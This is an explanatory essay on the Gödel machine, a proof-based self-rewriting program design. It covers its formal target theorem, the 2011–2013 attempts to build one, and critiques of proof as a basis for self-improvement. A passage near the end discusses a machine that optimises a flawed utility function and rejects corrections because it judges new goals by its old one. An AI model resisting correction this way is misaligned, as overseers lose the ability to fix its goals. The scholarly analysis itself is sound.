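# The Gödel machine and the case that proof-based self-rewriting is impractical

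## What a Gödel machine must prove before it rewrites itself

A Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a computer program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility, meaning its expected score under a formula that its designers supply at the start. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas of arithmetic that refer to their own provability. The program likewise contains a description of its own code, and it derives theorems about what that code will do. In *Gödel Machine*, a lecture published by Serious Science, Schmidhuber presents the design as a formal version of I. J. Good's informal 1965 remarks on an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve themselves and so become better at improving themselves.

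Schmidhuber, who invented the Gödel machine, began building one with his colleague Bas Steunebrink in 2011. In 2016 they and Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University argued that proof is the wrong foundation for self-improvement.

Much of that argument took place at the conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities like those of people. The organisers present the series as a return to AI's original goal after decades of work on narrow, specialised systems. The first conference took place in March 2008 at the University of Memphis, according to *AGI 2008* in dblp, a computer science bibliography. The bibliography also lists Schmidhuber and Thórisson among the editors of the 2011 proceedings.

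Schmidhuber's earlier self-modifying programs relied on measurement rather than proof. Under his success-story algorithm of the 1990s, a learner changed its own code and later undid any change that had not, as far as it could observe, led to faster gains in reward. But the full value of a change shows only over the rest of the learner's life, so a complete test of even one change would use up the time in which the learner was supposed to benefit from it. Checking a proof is quick by comparison, so Schmidhuber wanted to replace the long test with a proof of its outcome wherever such a proof exists.

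### The parts and the starting axioms

The usual names for the parts come from Steunebrink, whom Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed for *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. The solver does the useful work, such as steering a robot or answering a stream of queries. It can be any existing program, good or bad. The searcher looks for rewrites and for proofs that they are worth making. The scheduler divides computing time between the two. In the 2003 design, it initially gives the solver a fixed fraction and the searcher the rest. All three are ordinary software on an ordinary computer and can be rewritten.

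The searcher starts from axioms, statements that it may use without proof. Some describe how each hardware instruction changes memory from one clock cycle to the next and what resources it uses. Others specify which inputs count as reward or punishment, such as a signal that a robot has bumped into an obstacle. The environment axioms state what the designers know about how the world responds to the machine's outputs. They may assume only that the responses follow some unknown but computable probability distribution, or they may specify every response in advance. The designers also supply the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability theory, since the searcher has to derive theorems about expected values.

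Another group of axioms describes the machine's initial state, including the program that contains these axioms. A program can hold a full description of itself without circularity, just as it can print its own text.

The last axioms define the utility function. The typical choice is the expected sum of all rewards from the present moment to the end of the machine's life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

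Here s is the complete state of the machine, a string of bits that includes its software, and Env is the state of the environment. The term r(time) is the reward received in the current clock cycle, r(time + 1) the reward in the next, and T is the last cycle of the machine's life. E_μ stands for the expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities come from μ, the distribution over the environment's behaviour that the environment axioms describe. The vertical bar means "given": the expectation starts from the present state of machine and world. (In the 2003 text the sum runs to the expected end of life. The simpler form with T is from the short conference version, Schmidhuber, in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*.)

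The design does not depend on this formula, so designers could use worst-case reward or reward per unit of time instead. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that burns at least a litre of petrol an hour, must find hidden depots to refuel, and earns reward in proportion to how long it survives. Another is a machine that tries to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and earns a reward of 1 divided by the time it takes.

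### From search to rewrite

While the solver works, the searcher runs proof techniques, which are programs whose output is a proof. Each technique gets running time in proportion to a probability fixed in advance, typically higher for shorter programs. The searcher can therefore find a long but repetitive proof early if a short program generates it. Schmidhuber shows that this initial search is slower than the best available technique by at most a constant factor, though the constant may be enormous.

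A proof technique can extend a proof in only a few ways, none of which can introduce an invalid step. It can append an axiom or apply a rule of inference to earlier theorems. It can also read part of the machine's current memory and append the contents as a theorem with a time stamp, for instance that bits 6 to 9 held 1001 at cycle 7,775,555. This theorem needs no derivation because the computation has already shown it to be true. The instruction does nothing if reading those bits would alter them.

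The same technique can write a piece of code into a reserved area of memory called switchprog. This is the proposed rewrite, a program that will alter the machine's software if it ever runs. Next to it sits a single bit, switchbit, which starts at 0. Setting switchbit to 1 hands control to switchprog, and nothing can then stop the transfer. The whole question of whether and how the machine should change itself thus comes down to the value of one bit, and the searcher's task is to prove the following statement, the target theorem:

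u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The symbol t₁ denotes a particular clock cycle in the near future, s(t₁) is the machine's state at that cycle, and Env(t₁) the state of the environment. The sign ⊕ means "with this one replacement": take the state at t₁ as it is, except that switchbit has the value shown. On the left is the expected utility of a machine that starts the rewrite at t₁. On the right is the expected utility of the same machine, in the same world, when it leaves its software alone and carries on searching. (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber revised this formula when they came to build the machine.)

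The date t₁ is needed because proving and checking take time, and the machine's state changes meanwhile. Once a proof ends in a target theorem, a checking routine tests whether enough time remains before t₁. If so, it sets switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and starts switchprog. If not, it does not start switchprog.

Switchprog may then overwrite all of the software, but not what the hardware writes, such as the clock and the incoming data. A modest rewrite might change how time is divided between solver and searcher, or add useful theorems to the axioms to shorten later proofs. The machine might even replace its utility function if it can prove that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine with a known lifespan of 100 years that proves it should spend 10 of them building faster hardware.

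A Gödel machine can replace its proof searcher, just as it can replace the rest of its code, once the existing searcher proves that switching to a faster one is worthwhile. Marcus Hutter's earlier general problem solvers, HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l), also search for proofs about programs, but their provers are fixed. They therefore cannot remove their built-in constant slowdowns, which Schmidhuber puts at typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In some environments, a Gödel machine might delete its searcher altogether. For example, if repeating one simple action as fast as possible forever brings the greatest reward, running a searcher would only waste time.

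### A small case: replacing a slow sorting routine

Suppose the solver earns a reward for each order it processes, and each order requires sorting a list. Its sorting routine compares every item with every other and takes 10,000 cycles on a typical list. The searcher has written a short program into switchprog that would replace this routine with merge sort, which splits a list in two, sorts the halves and merges them. Merge sort would take 1,000 cycles on such a list, and installing it would take 40,000. The searcher must prove four things before the replacement can go ahead.

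1. The new routine is correct. On every list that the solver may meet, it must return what the rest of the software needs. If some other part of the program relies on the order in which the old routine left equal items, the new one must preserve that order too.
2. It is faster on this hardware. The textbook result that merge sort scales better does not settle the matter, because on very short lists the simple routine can win. The proof has to derive cycle counts from the hardware axioms for lists of the lengths that will actually occur.
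3. The saved cycles will turn into reward. At 9,000 cycles saved per list, the installation has paid for itself by the fifth list, so the environment axioms must imply that enough orders are still to come before the end of the machine's life. If orders arrive once an hour and the solver stands idle in between, faster sorting earns nothing and the target theorem is false.
4. Switching now is better than searching on. A still faster routine might turn up later, and the proof has to take that chance into account.

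The fourth item may be fairly easy to prove in this case, even though it concerns discoveries that nobody has made yet. The rewrite leaves the searcher intact, so the new machine can still find the even faster routine, and it uses merge sort until then. A rewrite that also removed the searcher would need a much harder proof, covering everything the searcher might otherwise have found.

The proof only has to establish which side of the inequality is larger, not the exact utilities. In Schmidhuber's example, which is similar to the sorting case, doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines may be provably worthwhile regardless of the exact gain, because installing the change takes negligible time compared with the machine's lifetime.

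### The global optimality theorem

A Gödel machine accepts the first rewrite it can justify. Schmidhuber uses the global optimality theorem to answer the worry that it might therefore take a small improvement and miss a large one. The theorem applies to any utility function that can be written in the formal language, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent. Under these conditions, whenever the machine rewrites itself because it has proved a target theorem, starting that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one.

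The proof takes only a few lines because the target theorem already accounts for later rewrites. Its right-hand side is the utility of leaving switchbit at 0, in which case the machine continues to search and may later find and carry out other rewrites. That utility includes the value of those rewrites, discounted by the time it takes to find them. Suppose that installing any new sorting routine takes a lot of computing time, and that a much better one than merge sort is likely to turn up within minutes. Waiting then has the higher expected utility, so the target theorem for merge sort is false, and a searcher with true axioms will not prove it.

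The left-hand side is the expected utility of the machine's whole remaining life, including any further changes the rewritten machine will make, so it already accounts for the risk that a sound change now leads to a ruinous one later. In the Serious Science lecture, Schmidhuber concludes that learning, learning to learn, and all the levels above them become a single level, since a proof that a change is useful is also a proof that it is a good basis for later changes. A formal system may not be able to provide such proofs about successors that rely on the same system. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that Löb's theorem, a result about what such systems can prove about their own proofs, was a possible obstacle.

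The theorem establishes less than the phrase "globally optimal" suggests. It shows that making the rewrite is better than waiting for the present searcher, at its present speed, to find something else. A better program may exist, even one that would fit on the same hardware, but it does not count in the comparison if the searcher would never reach it. The result also depends on the given utility function, and a machine with a badly chosen one will pursue it just as rigorously. Finally, the result depends on the axioms, which the theorem assumes only to be consistent. Consistent axioms can still be false, and if the environment axioms misdescribe the world, a valid proof can lead to a harmful rewrite.

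### The limits that Schmidhuber states

Schmidhuber described the main limits in 2003. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, with axioms that a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Some of those statements may be target theorems, so even with unlimited time and memory, a Gödel machine must skip real improvements that it cannot prove from its axioms. For some environments and utility functions, it will never prove any target theorem and will run its initial solver for its whole lifetime. Schmidhuber cites Blum's speed-up theorem here, which shows that for some problems, every program that solves them has a much faster alternative. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, adds Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding non-trivial questions about what programs compute.

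The other limit is finite time and memory. A real machine cannot use an improvement whose proof exists but is too long to find or store. This is the limit that matters to anyone who wants to build a Gödel machine, because it applies to ordinary, useful rewrites as well as contrived cases.

Neither limit troubled Schmidhuber much at the time. He wrote in the conference version that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans cannot do much either. This overlooks that people often adopt improvements without proof after testing them, as his own success-story algorithm did. He expected small rewrites to be easier to prove useful than total ones. His example is an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., when the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it should be able to prove that leaving now is better than going hungry. He left open the practical question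 of which general theorems to give the proof searcher as extra axioms so that it would not have to prove them itself.

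## Attempts to build a Gödel machine, 2011 to 2013

In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), Steunebrink and Schmidhuber wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had fully implemented a Gödel machine in the eight years since Schmidhuber proposed it. They were trying to do so, and wrote that it was "not as hard as it may seem at first sight". They had already built a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a computer, to run the Gödel machine's code. While working on the implementation, they had also found where the 2003 specification was too vague to program from.

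### A specification to program from

They identified three problems. The original utility function sums rewards over points in time, but a program is a sequence of instructions, and getting from one to the other is tricky. The original target theorem mentions switchbit but not switchprog, the rewrite that the bit would start. It was also unclear how the machine's state should represent the environment, its probabilities, the machine's lifetime and the reward function, all of which the searcher needs for its proofs.

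Their repair starts from the continuation, an explicit representation of the instructions that a program is about to execute. They give this example:

{ A(); if B() then C() else D() }

The program will run A, then B, and then either C or D, depending on the result of B. Nobody can tell which until B has run, so there is no point in spelling out their instructions yet. A continuation shows what a program will do in the future, whereas a call stack, which programmers consult more often, shows how the program reached its present point.

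Utility now depends on a state and a continuation:

u_s̄(s, c) = E_μ [ r_s̄(s, env) + E_κ [ u_s̄(s′, c′) | env ] ]

The left-hand side is the expected total reward from running continuation c in state s. It equals the reward r for being in state s when the environment is env, plus the expected utility of the state s′ and the continuation c′ that follow once the machine has executed the first instruction of c. The function calls itself once per instruction and stops when no instructions remain. The machine's life also ends at that point in this version, so the formula needs neither the clock nor the lifetime T. E_μ averages over the environments that the machine considers possible, using probabilities held in the machine's state, and E_κ averages over the possible results of the instruction, using probabilities held in the continuation.

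Suppose a robot has only two instructions left, press_lever() and read_sensor(). Pressing the lever has one possible result and brings no reward by itself. Reading the sensor brings a reward of 10 with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2. The utility is 0 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Real programs contain long stretches of steps that add zero, because most instructions have a single result and take in nothing from outside.

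In the formula, s̄ is the state of the machine doing the evaluating, and s is the state being evaluated, which may lie in a future where the rewrite has already happened. The reward and utility functions always come from s̄. If they came from s, a switchprog that installed a new reward function giving a million points per instruction, whatever happens, would score higher than every real improvement, even though it gains nothing by the original function. The global optimality theorem would then no longer hold. The model of the environment, however, has to come from s. A robot that is going to look into a room will have more information about the room afterwards, and the calculation should use that later information.

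With these definitions, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber can name the rewrite in the target theorem itself:

u_s̄(s, {wait_until(t); switchprog()}) > u_s̄(s, {scheduler()})

Here s is a state that the machine is predicted to be in before time t. On the left, the machine waits until t and then runs switchprog, while on the right it runs the scheduler as usual. Since switchprog may overwrite the scheduler, its last instruction has to start a scheduler, old or new, if the machine still needs one.

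Dropping T creates a difficulty that the 2011 paper does not discuss. A scheduler that loops forever never runs out of instructions, so the recursion never stops. If the machine keeps earning reward, both sides of the inequality can be infinite, and then neither is larger. Designers would have to give the machine a finite lifetime or give less weight to distant rewards.

### Testing candidates or deriving theorems

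The searcher can use the new target theorem in two ways. In the first, it writes a candidate switchprog, for instance one that applies an optimisation technique from modern compilers, and picks a time t far enough ahead to allow for the evaluation. It then runs both continuations on a sandboxed copy of the machine's current state until it can show whether the inequality is true. If it is true, the machine replaces its current state with the copy, waits until t and runs switchprog. If it is false, or if t passes first, the searcher writes another candidate.

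The other way is to start from axioms and rules of inference, derive theorems, and compare each with the target theorem. This is closer to the 2003 design. Hybrids are also possible, which is why the paper's title includes the word "family."

Testing a candidate in the sandbox cannot by itself prove the inequality, which covers the rest of the machine's lifetime. A copy running on the same computer cannot execute years of future instructions in the minutes before t, and it would interact only with the machine's model of the world. In the earlier sorting example, a sandbox run could show that merge sort is faster on a typical list, but not that it is always correct or that enough orders are still to come. Running the candidate may save some derivations, but most of the proof has to come from a general argument.

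Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also claim that "gödelizing" an existing program, which means adding a searcher and a scheduler to it, is "always harmless". Before the first rewrite, the searcher does little except use a fixed share of processing time, say 50%, and they write that a machine twice as fast easily makes up for this. But the original program would also run twice as fast on that machine, so the gödelized version is still slower. Whether it is worth the slowdown depends on when the first useful rewrite arrives.

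The paper gives no estimate of that. Suppose the first rewrite comes after ten years and triples the solver's speed, while the searcher keeps its half of the time. By then the solver has done five years' worth of work, while the original program would have done ten on the same hardware. The solver then works one and a half times as fast as the original and catches up twenty years after the start. If the machine's life ends sooner, or no rewrite ever arrives, adding the searcher was a net loss. The bound Schmidhuber proved for the initial proof search does not help, since it allows a constant slowdown of any size. Another of the 2011 suggestions, starting the machine with Hutter's HSEARCH as its solver, does not help either. It would guarantee good performance on sufficiently large problems from the first day, but with HSEARCH's enormous constant overhead.

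The word "harmless" also assumes a well-chosen utility function, as the paper itself cautions.

### A language for self-inspection

A searcher cannot reason about continuations unless the running program can access its own continuation. Most modern programming languages prevent this by hiding the call stack and other internals, because people find self-modifying code hard to follow and easy to get wrong. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber took up the problem in "Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation", a chapter in Wang and Goertzel's (2012) collection *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*. The chapter is about self-reflection, a running program's ability to inspect and change its own code and state.

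The chapter borrows two requirements from the computer scientist Christian Queinnec. A program must be able to obtain its computational context at any moment, meaning its continuation and the current values of its variables. It must also be able to modify the interpreter, the program that reads and runs its code.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber first try to meet these requirements in the lambda calculus, a minimal theoretical language in which everything is a function. Adding two commands that return the current variables and the current continuation is easy, but the commands return a sealed function, which the program can run but cannot inspect or edit. Extending the language with numbers and conditionals creates another problem, because the interpreter defines addition using the addition of whatever interpreter is running it, which does the same in turn. Computer scientists call this endless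 series of interpreters, each running the next, a reflective tower, and any real system has to end it somewhere.

One solution uses meta-circular evaluators, which are interpreters written in the language they interpret. Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, suits this because its programs have the same form as its data. An evaluator runs a second evaluator, which runs the Gödel machine's scheduler. Both evaluators look up their functions in one shared table, which the scheduler can read and change. When the scheduler replaces one of the evaluator's entries, it changes how its own code runs. This approach needs no new hardware or language, but it is slow and still depends on basic operations and processor instructions that no program can alter.

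The authors prefer a small language of their own, which they call a functional self-reflective system. Its interpreter consists of a few short, fast operations that the program cannot change. Everything else, including the program, its variables and its continuation (the instructions still to be run), is stored as ordinary linked pairs, so the commands that edit a list can also edit the continuation. At each step, the interpreter takes the next function off the continuation and applies it. A program can both read and replace its continuation with a single command, swap-continuation, which exchanges the current continuation for another.

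This is slightly more restrictive than the 2003 design, in which all of the machine's software could be rewritten, because the interpreter here is as fixed as the hardware. But it makes the system easier to reason about. Programmers know exactly how it represents each function in memory and how many memory allocations each basic operation performs, and a searcher needs such facts to prove anything about speed or memory use. The long-term plan in the 2011 paper avoided this trade-off by writing the Gödel machine in assembly language, in which a program can already read and overwrite itself. The designers would then have to write axioms for a real processor's instruction set.

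In the discussion section, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber call the language a suitable core for a Gödel machine and say they are using a similar one in their "ongoing actual implementation". They had extended it with a stack of continuations so that the solver and searcher could take turns. They had not shown a proof searcher written in it, axioms describing it, or a rewrite of any program.

### Sleight and the missing proof

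By October 2013, when Muehlhauser interviewed Steunebrink, the language had become Sleight, a working programming system. It has a compiler that translates Scheme into Sleight code and a virtual machine that runs the result. A Sleight program can read and change the virtual machine's internal registers, including the call stack and all variable assignments. Those variables include the program's code, so the program can also rewrite its own source while running. Several processes can run at the same time and modify one another. A process can easily cripple itself, but according to Steunebrink it cannot crash the virtual machine.

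Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and can interrupt itself between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer of the time, this gave a program about 50 million chances per second to start inspecting itself. Steunebrink contrasted this with a machine that can make any change to its own registers, but only at 2 a.m. each night. Inspection normally pauses the process being inspected, but a program can also let the process continue and observe it as it changes.

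Sleight also does without the tower. It has a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states, called the metacontinuation. When a program in the tower would move to the interpreter that is running it, Sleight takes a saved state off the stack and continues from there. To go the other way, it puts the current state on the stack. Steunebrink called the result a "reflective bungalow". Experimental languages of the 1980s had already used a metacontinuation, and he added the fine-grained interruption.

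Steunebrink considered the technical problem of self-reflection solved, and Sleight supports that claim. The rest of the Gödel machine was still "ongoing work", and he was collaborating on it with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At the time, he was encoding Sleight's operational semantics (the rules for what each instruction does) inside a program that Sleight runs. These rules correspond to the hardware axioms of the 2003 design, and a searcher cannot prove anything about its own code without them.

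Steunebrink had no results from proof search to report either. He said it would be interesting to see how well existing automated theorem provers worked in a Gödel machine. Provers normally rely on their subject staying fixed while they run. In a Gödel machine, the prover would reason about running code that includes the prover itself, under limits on time and memory. He called this uncharted territory. None of the three publications contains a proof of the target theorem, even for a toy program with one slow subroutine.

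No later publication appears to report a completed Gödel machine. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) describe a different system, Holon, which combines symbolic and numerical inference. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-authored, calls the reliance on formal proofs "practically challenging" and instead uses test results to choose changes to coding agents. Its theorem linking this method to the Gödel machine assumes that proofs take no time, which removes the difficulty that Steunebrink would have faced next. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also replaces the proof of each improvement, in its case with a statistical test. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) still describes the Gödel machine as a theoretical system.

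The nearest thing to a counterexample is an agent that Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*. The agent rewrites its own code, and its output is verified in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. After 15 generations of rewriting, the share of problems it solved on a separate test set had risen from 12.7% to 45.1%. But Lean checks only the agent's solutions to mathematics problems. The system favours rewrites that score well on such problems, without first proving that they will help.

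Steunebrink did not put all his hopes in proof in 2013 either. He told Muehlhauser that one could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for it to transform the world, but that he was "not too optimistic" about this working. He expected that people would have to spend a great deal of time testing and correcting such systems, much as parents and schools do with children. He said he was "hedging" his bets by continuing with the Gödel machine while he, Thórisson and others were already building AERA, a cognitive architecture meant to grow in that way.

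## Why critics say proof cannot carry self-improvement in practice

By 2016, three years after that interview, Steunebrink had moved from hedging to open criticism. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, which he wrote with Thórisson and Schmidhuber, names three problems that they considered fatal to people's trust in proofs about such systems: provably useful changes are too hard to find, the axioms never match the real world, and Löb's theorem keeps a machine from trusting its successors. The paper gives each problem at most a paragraph, and most of the technical detail is in older papers.

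### The cost of search

The search objection runs as follows.

1. A Gödel machine can change itself only after its searcher has found both the change and a proof that the change is useful.
2. Either its axioms are powerful enough to make such proofs easy to find, or the searcher has to look for them with little guidance.
3. To write such powerful axioms, the designers would need tremendous foresight about which improvements the machine will want.
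4. Without them, the search is likely to be so expensive that it never finishes.

Proof search is therefore not a practical source of improvements, because either the designers have done the essential work themselves or the machine runs out of time.

How expensive the search is depends on the searcher. Schmidhuber proposed to start with what he called bias-optimal proof search, which runs in phases i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i, it takes every proof technique w whose prior probability P(w) is at least 2⁻ⁱ, runs it for at most 2ⁱ × P(w) steps, and then undoes whatever the technique wrote to memory. The time limits double from one phase to the next, and a technique with twice the probability gets twice the time. One that needs t steps to produce its proof succeeds in the first phase in which 2ⁱ × P(w) reaches t. The whole search up to that point costs about

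t / P(w)

steps, give or take a small factor for the earlier phases.

Suppose, for illustration, that the only technique leading to a target theorem is a 60-bit program that runs for one microsecond. If each bit halves a program's probability, P(w) is 2⁻⁶⁰, and the searcher needs about 2⁶⁰ microseconds, or about 36,500 years. A prior that raised this program's probability to 2⁻²⁰ would cut the search to about one second. Sixty bits is less than eight characters of ordinary text, so a realistic technique would probably be longer, and each additional bit would double the search time.

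Schmidhuber proved that this search has the optimal order of complexity, but that order describes only how fast the running time grows as problems get harder. If some technique w proves theorems of difficulty k in f(k) steps, the search needs about f(k)/P(w) steps. Since P(w) does not depend on k, the notation for orders of complexity treats 1/P(w) as a constant and drops it. A search that takes a second and one that takes 36,500 years can therefore have the same order.

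Hutter's AIXI(t,l) requires a similarly large amount of computation. As Schmidhuber describes it, this reward-maximising agent examines every proof up to a chosen length L before it first acts, which takes a number of steps proportional to L × 2ᴸ. For proofs of up to only 100 bits, that is about 10³² steps.

A Gödel machine can reduce its constant by rewriting its searcher or by reusing techniques that have worked. To reuse them, it stores each successful technique and spends half of its later search time on programs that start with the latest one. A new proof that needs only 20 further bits would then take seconds. But both methods require the machine to prove a first target theorem, which takes 36,500 years in the illustration. Until then, the machine depends on what its designers built in, as Schmidhuber partly conceded when he asked which theorems they should add as axioms.

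Steunebrink and colleagues neither bound nor measure how much computation the search takes. The arithmetic supports their criticism if the searcher starts from a simple prior such as program length, but it does not settle the question for a searcher that has learned where proofs are usually found.

### What learned provers change

Asked whether automated theorem proving was too hard, Schmidhuber pointed to the four-colour theorem, whose proof relies heavily on computer search. A much stronger example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released on November 20, 2026. It was found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker accepted all 1,484,729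 declarations on which the main theorems rest. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also produced with Claude. Searching through programs in order of length would not have found either version.

A trained language model serves as a far better P(w) in the formula above, because it gives high probability to steps like those that worked in earlier proofs. Schmidhuber's design allows such a prover, since the global optimality theorem holds for whatever searcher the machine starts with. The prover's mistakes do no harm because the machine accepts only valid steps. Long proofs are therefore no longer out of reach, and the search objection is much weaker.

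But Alpöge and Claude began with a precise statement that mathematicians had wanted to settle since 1859, and with axioms that nobody disputes. A Gödel machine has to find the rewrite as well as the proof, and its designers have to supply axioms about hardware, rewards and the outside world. A learned prover may make the target theorem harder to prove, because the theorem compares the value of the rewrite with the value of carrying on with the present searcher. If that searcher is a neural network with billions of parameters, proving anything about what it will find in the next hour is much harder than it would be for a short program that tries candidates in a fixed order.

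Proofs about programs are closer to what a Gödel machine needs than proofs in pure mathematics. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, calls generating verified software the harder of the two problems. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) describes how much labour such proofs took before AI could help. The operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof that it meets its specification runs to about 165,000 lines. When the developers later added one feature, they needed about a person-year to verify the kernel again. A machine that keeps rewriting itself would have to repeat this re-verification over and over. However, Donaldson also thinks that the models of late 2025 were a step change, and that verification projects of this kind might soon become mainstream.

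*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on 500 real issues from Python projects, each with a formal specification, an exact statement of what the repaired code must do. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the issues without a specification and 95.1% when given a correct one. When it had to write its own specification and verify its code against it, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. The usual fault was that they covered only part of the required behaviour.

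On these tasks, the bottleneck is deciding what to prove. A Gödel machine avoids part of this problem because its target theorem always has the same form, but its designers face the difficulty of writing the utility function and axioms that give the theorem its meaning.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes the system closest in form to a Gödel machine, a small interpreter. A program running on it can change the interpreter's rule for applying functions, but only by supplying a proof that Lean accepts. One such change lets a number act as a multiplier, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The interpreter rejects a change that would double every numerical result. Steunebrink never reported a proof-checked rewrite of a running system like this one. However, the proof establishes only that programs which worked before will still give the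 same results. It does not have to show that the change is useful, so it needs no axioms about rewards or the outside world.

### Axioms for a world that nobody can fully describe

A formal proof shows that a system will fulfil its purpose if certain assumptions, or axioms, hold. Steunebrink and colleagues argue that these assumptions will always be idealised, inaccurate and incomplete, because the real world is complex and only partly observable. They conclude that such proofs are "worthless" as a guide to how the system will perform in its environment. Its behaviour is undefined once it meets a situation that nobody foresaw.

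Schmidhuber answered a version of this objection years earlier. The machine proves theorems about expected utility, so its proofs don't require certainty about what will happen. One of his sample theorems states that, under certain conditions, a particular input will arrive within 15,597 cycles with a probability above 0.998. The hardware may also be unreliable, in which case the theorems hold only with a stated probability.

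This reply works well in simple cases. In the earlier sorting example, merge sort saved 9,000 cycles per order and took 40,000 cycles to install. Suppose another 1,000 orders will come with probability p, and otherwise none will. The expected saving is p × 9,000,000 cycles, so if saved cycles bring reward, the rewrite is worthwhile whenever p is above about 0.44%. The designers could be badly wrong about p and the machine would still make the right choice, so such a proof is not worthless.

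However, the proof does not establish p or show that the designers' probability distribution covers every possibility that matters. Suppose the customers' software discards any reply that arrives in under 2,000 cycles, as a guard against faulty servers. Merge sort takes 1,000 cycles, so its replies would earn nothing. If the axioms omit this rule, the machine can still validly prove that it should install merge sort.

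The designers could weaken the axioms to assume only that the world's responses follow some computable probability distribution. This allows for the customers' filter, but also for every other computable rule, including rules that penalize any change. To compare two options, the machine has to weight these possible worlds, and the choice of weights is another unproved assumption. If the designers instead require a rewrite to be better in every possible world, hardly any rewrite will qualify.

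Ma and colleagues faced the same problem on a small scale. They could not verify every function that repaired code calls, so they wrote axioms describing the functions that the repair leaves unchanged. They tested each axiom by running the real function on many inputs, some random and some chosen to cause trouble, and rejected the axiom if any result violated it. Their proofs therefore depend on assumptions that only testing supports. The proofs were still useful, because verification exposed faults in about a quarter of the patches that had passed every hidden test.

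Steunebrink and colleagues call their experience-based approach complementary to proof and expect that designers could formally verify parts of such a system. Their argument about axioms is convincing against using proof as the only foundation, but much weaker against using it alongside other methods.

The utility function is also one of the axioms. According to a footnote in the 2016 paper, human designers are not wise enough to specify a flawlessly benevolent machine, and a machine that proves each change correct by its initial utility function might optimise a flawed one perfectly. Such a machine would also reject most corrections, because it would evaluate any new utility function by the old one, and a correct function will usually score worse by a flawed one.

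The audit by Ma and colleagues suggests how easily such errors arise. The AI left gaps in many of its specifications even though the repairs in the benchmark change on average only two functions and 14 lines of code, whereas a utility function has to cover everything the machine will do in its lifetime. But people also give flawed goals to systems that learn from experience, so the footnote is an argument against fixing the goal permanently at the start.

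### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Suppose machine A is considering whether to turn itself into machine B, which has a faster searcher but uses the same axioms. B will later make rewrites of its own. A cannot check them now, because B has not found them yet. It would like to reason like this:

1. B will rewrite itself only if it has proved from these axioms that the rewrite is useful.
2. Whatever these axioms prove is true.
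3. Therefore B's rewrites will be useful, and it is safe to become B.

A can confirm the first line by inspecting B's code, but it cannot prove the second. By Löb's theorem (1955), a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only if it can prove the statement S itself. A can therefore guarantee in advance that B's proof of S would be correct only if A could prove S without B. No consistent system can do this for every statement, since some statements are false. Doing it for 0 = 1 would amount to proving that the system is consistent, which Gödel had shown to be impossible.

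Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Fallenstein and Soares applied it to Gödel machines in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). Steunebrink and colleagues cite both papers and conclude that a proof-based machine will "progressively and necessarily" lose trust in its future selves.

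This obstacle complicates even the sorting example. Switching to merge sort doesn't change the proof searcher, but the faster machine may reach later rewrites at different times and in a different order. The proof has to show that any harm from these differences doesn't cancel the gain.

Schmidhuber answered a related question, whether later changes might be destructive, by saying that the target theorem already covers them. He is right about what the theorem would guarantee once the machine had proved it, but Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Soares doubt that the machine can prove it, and the global optimality theorem does not address that doubt. Schmidhuber gave his answer years before their papers appeared, and in 2016 he endorsed the objection himself.

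Fallenstein and Soares study a simplified agent with a default action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that the suggestion is at least as good as the default. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had described the aim as an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The design relies on the suggestions for the benefit and on the default and the proof check to prevent destruction.

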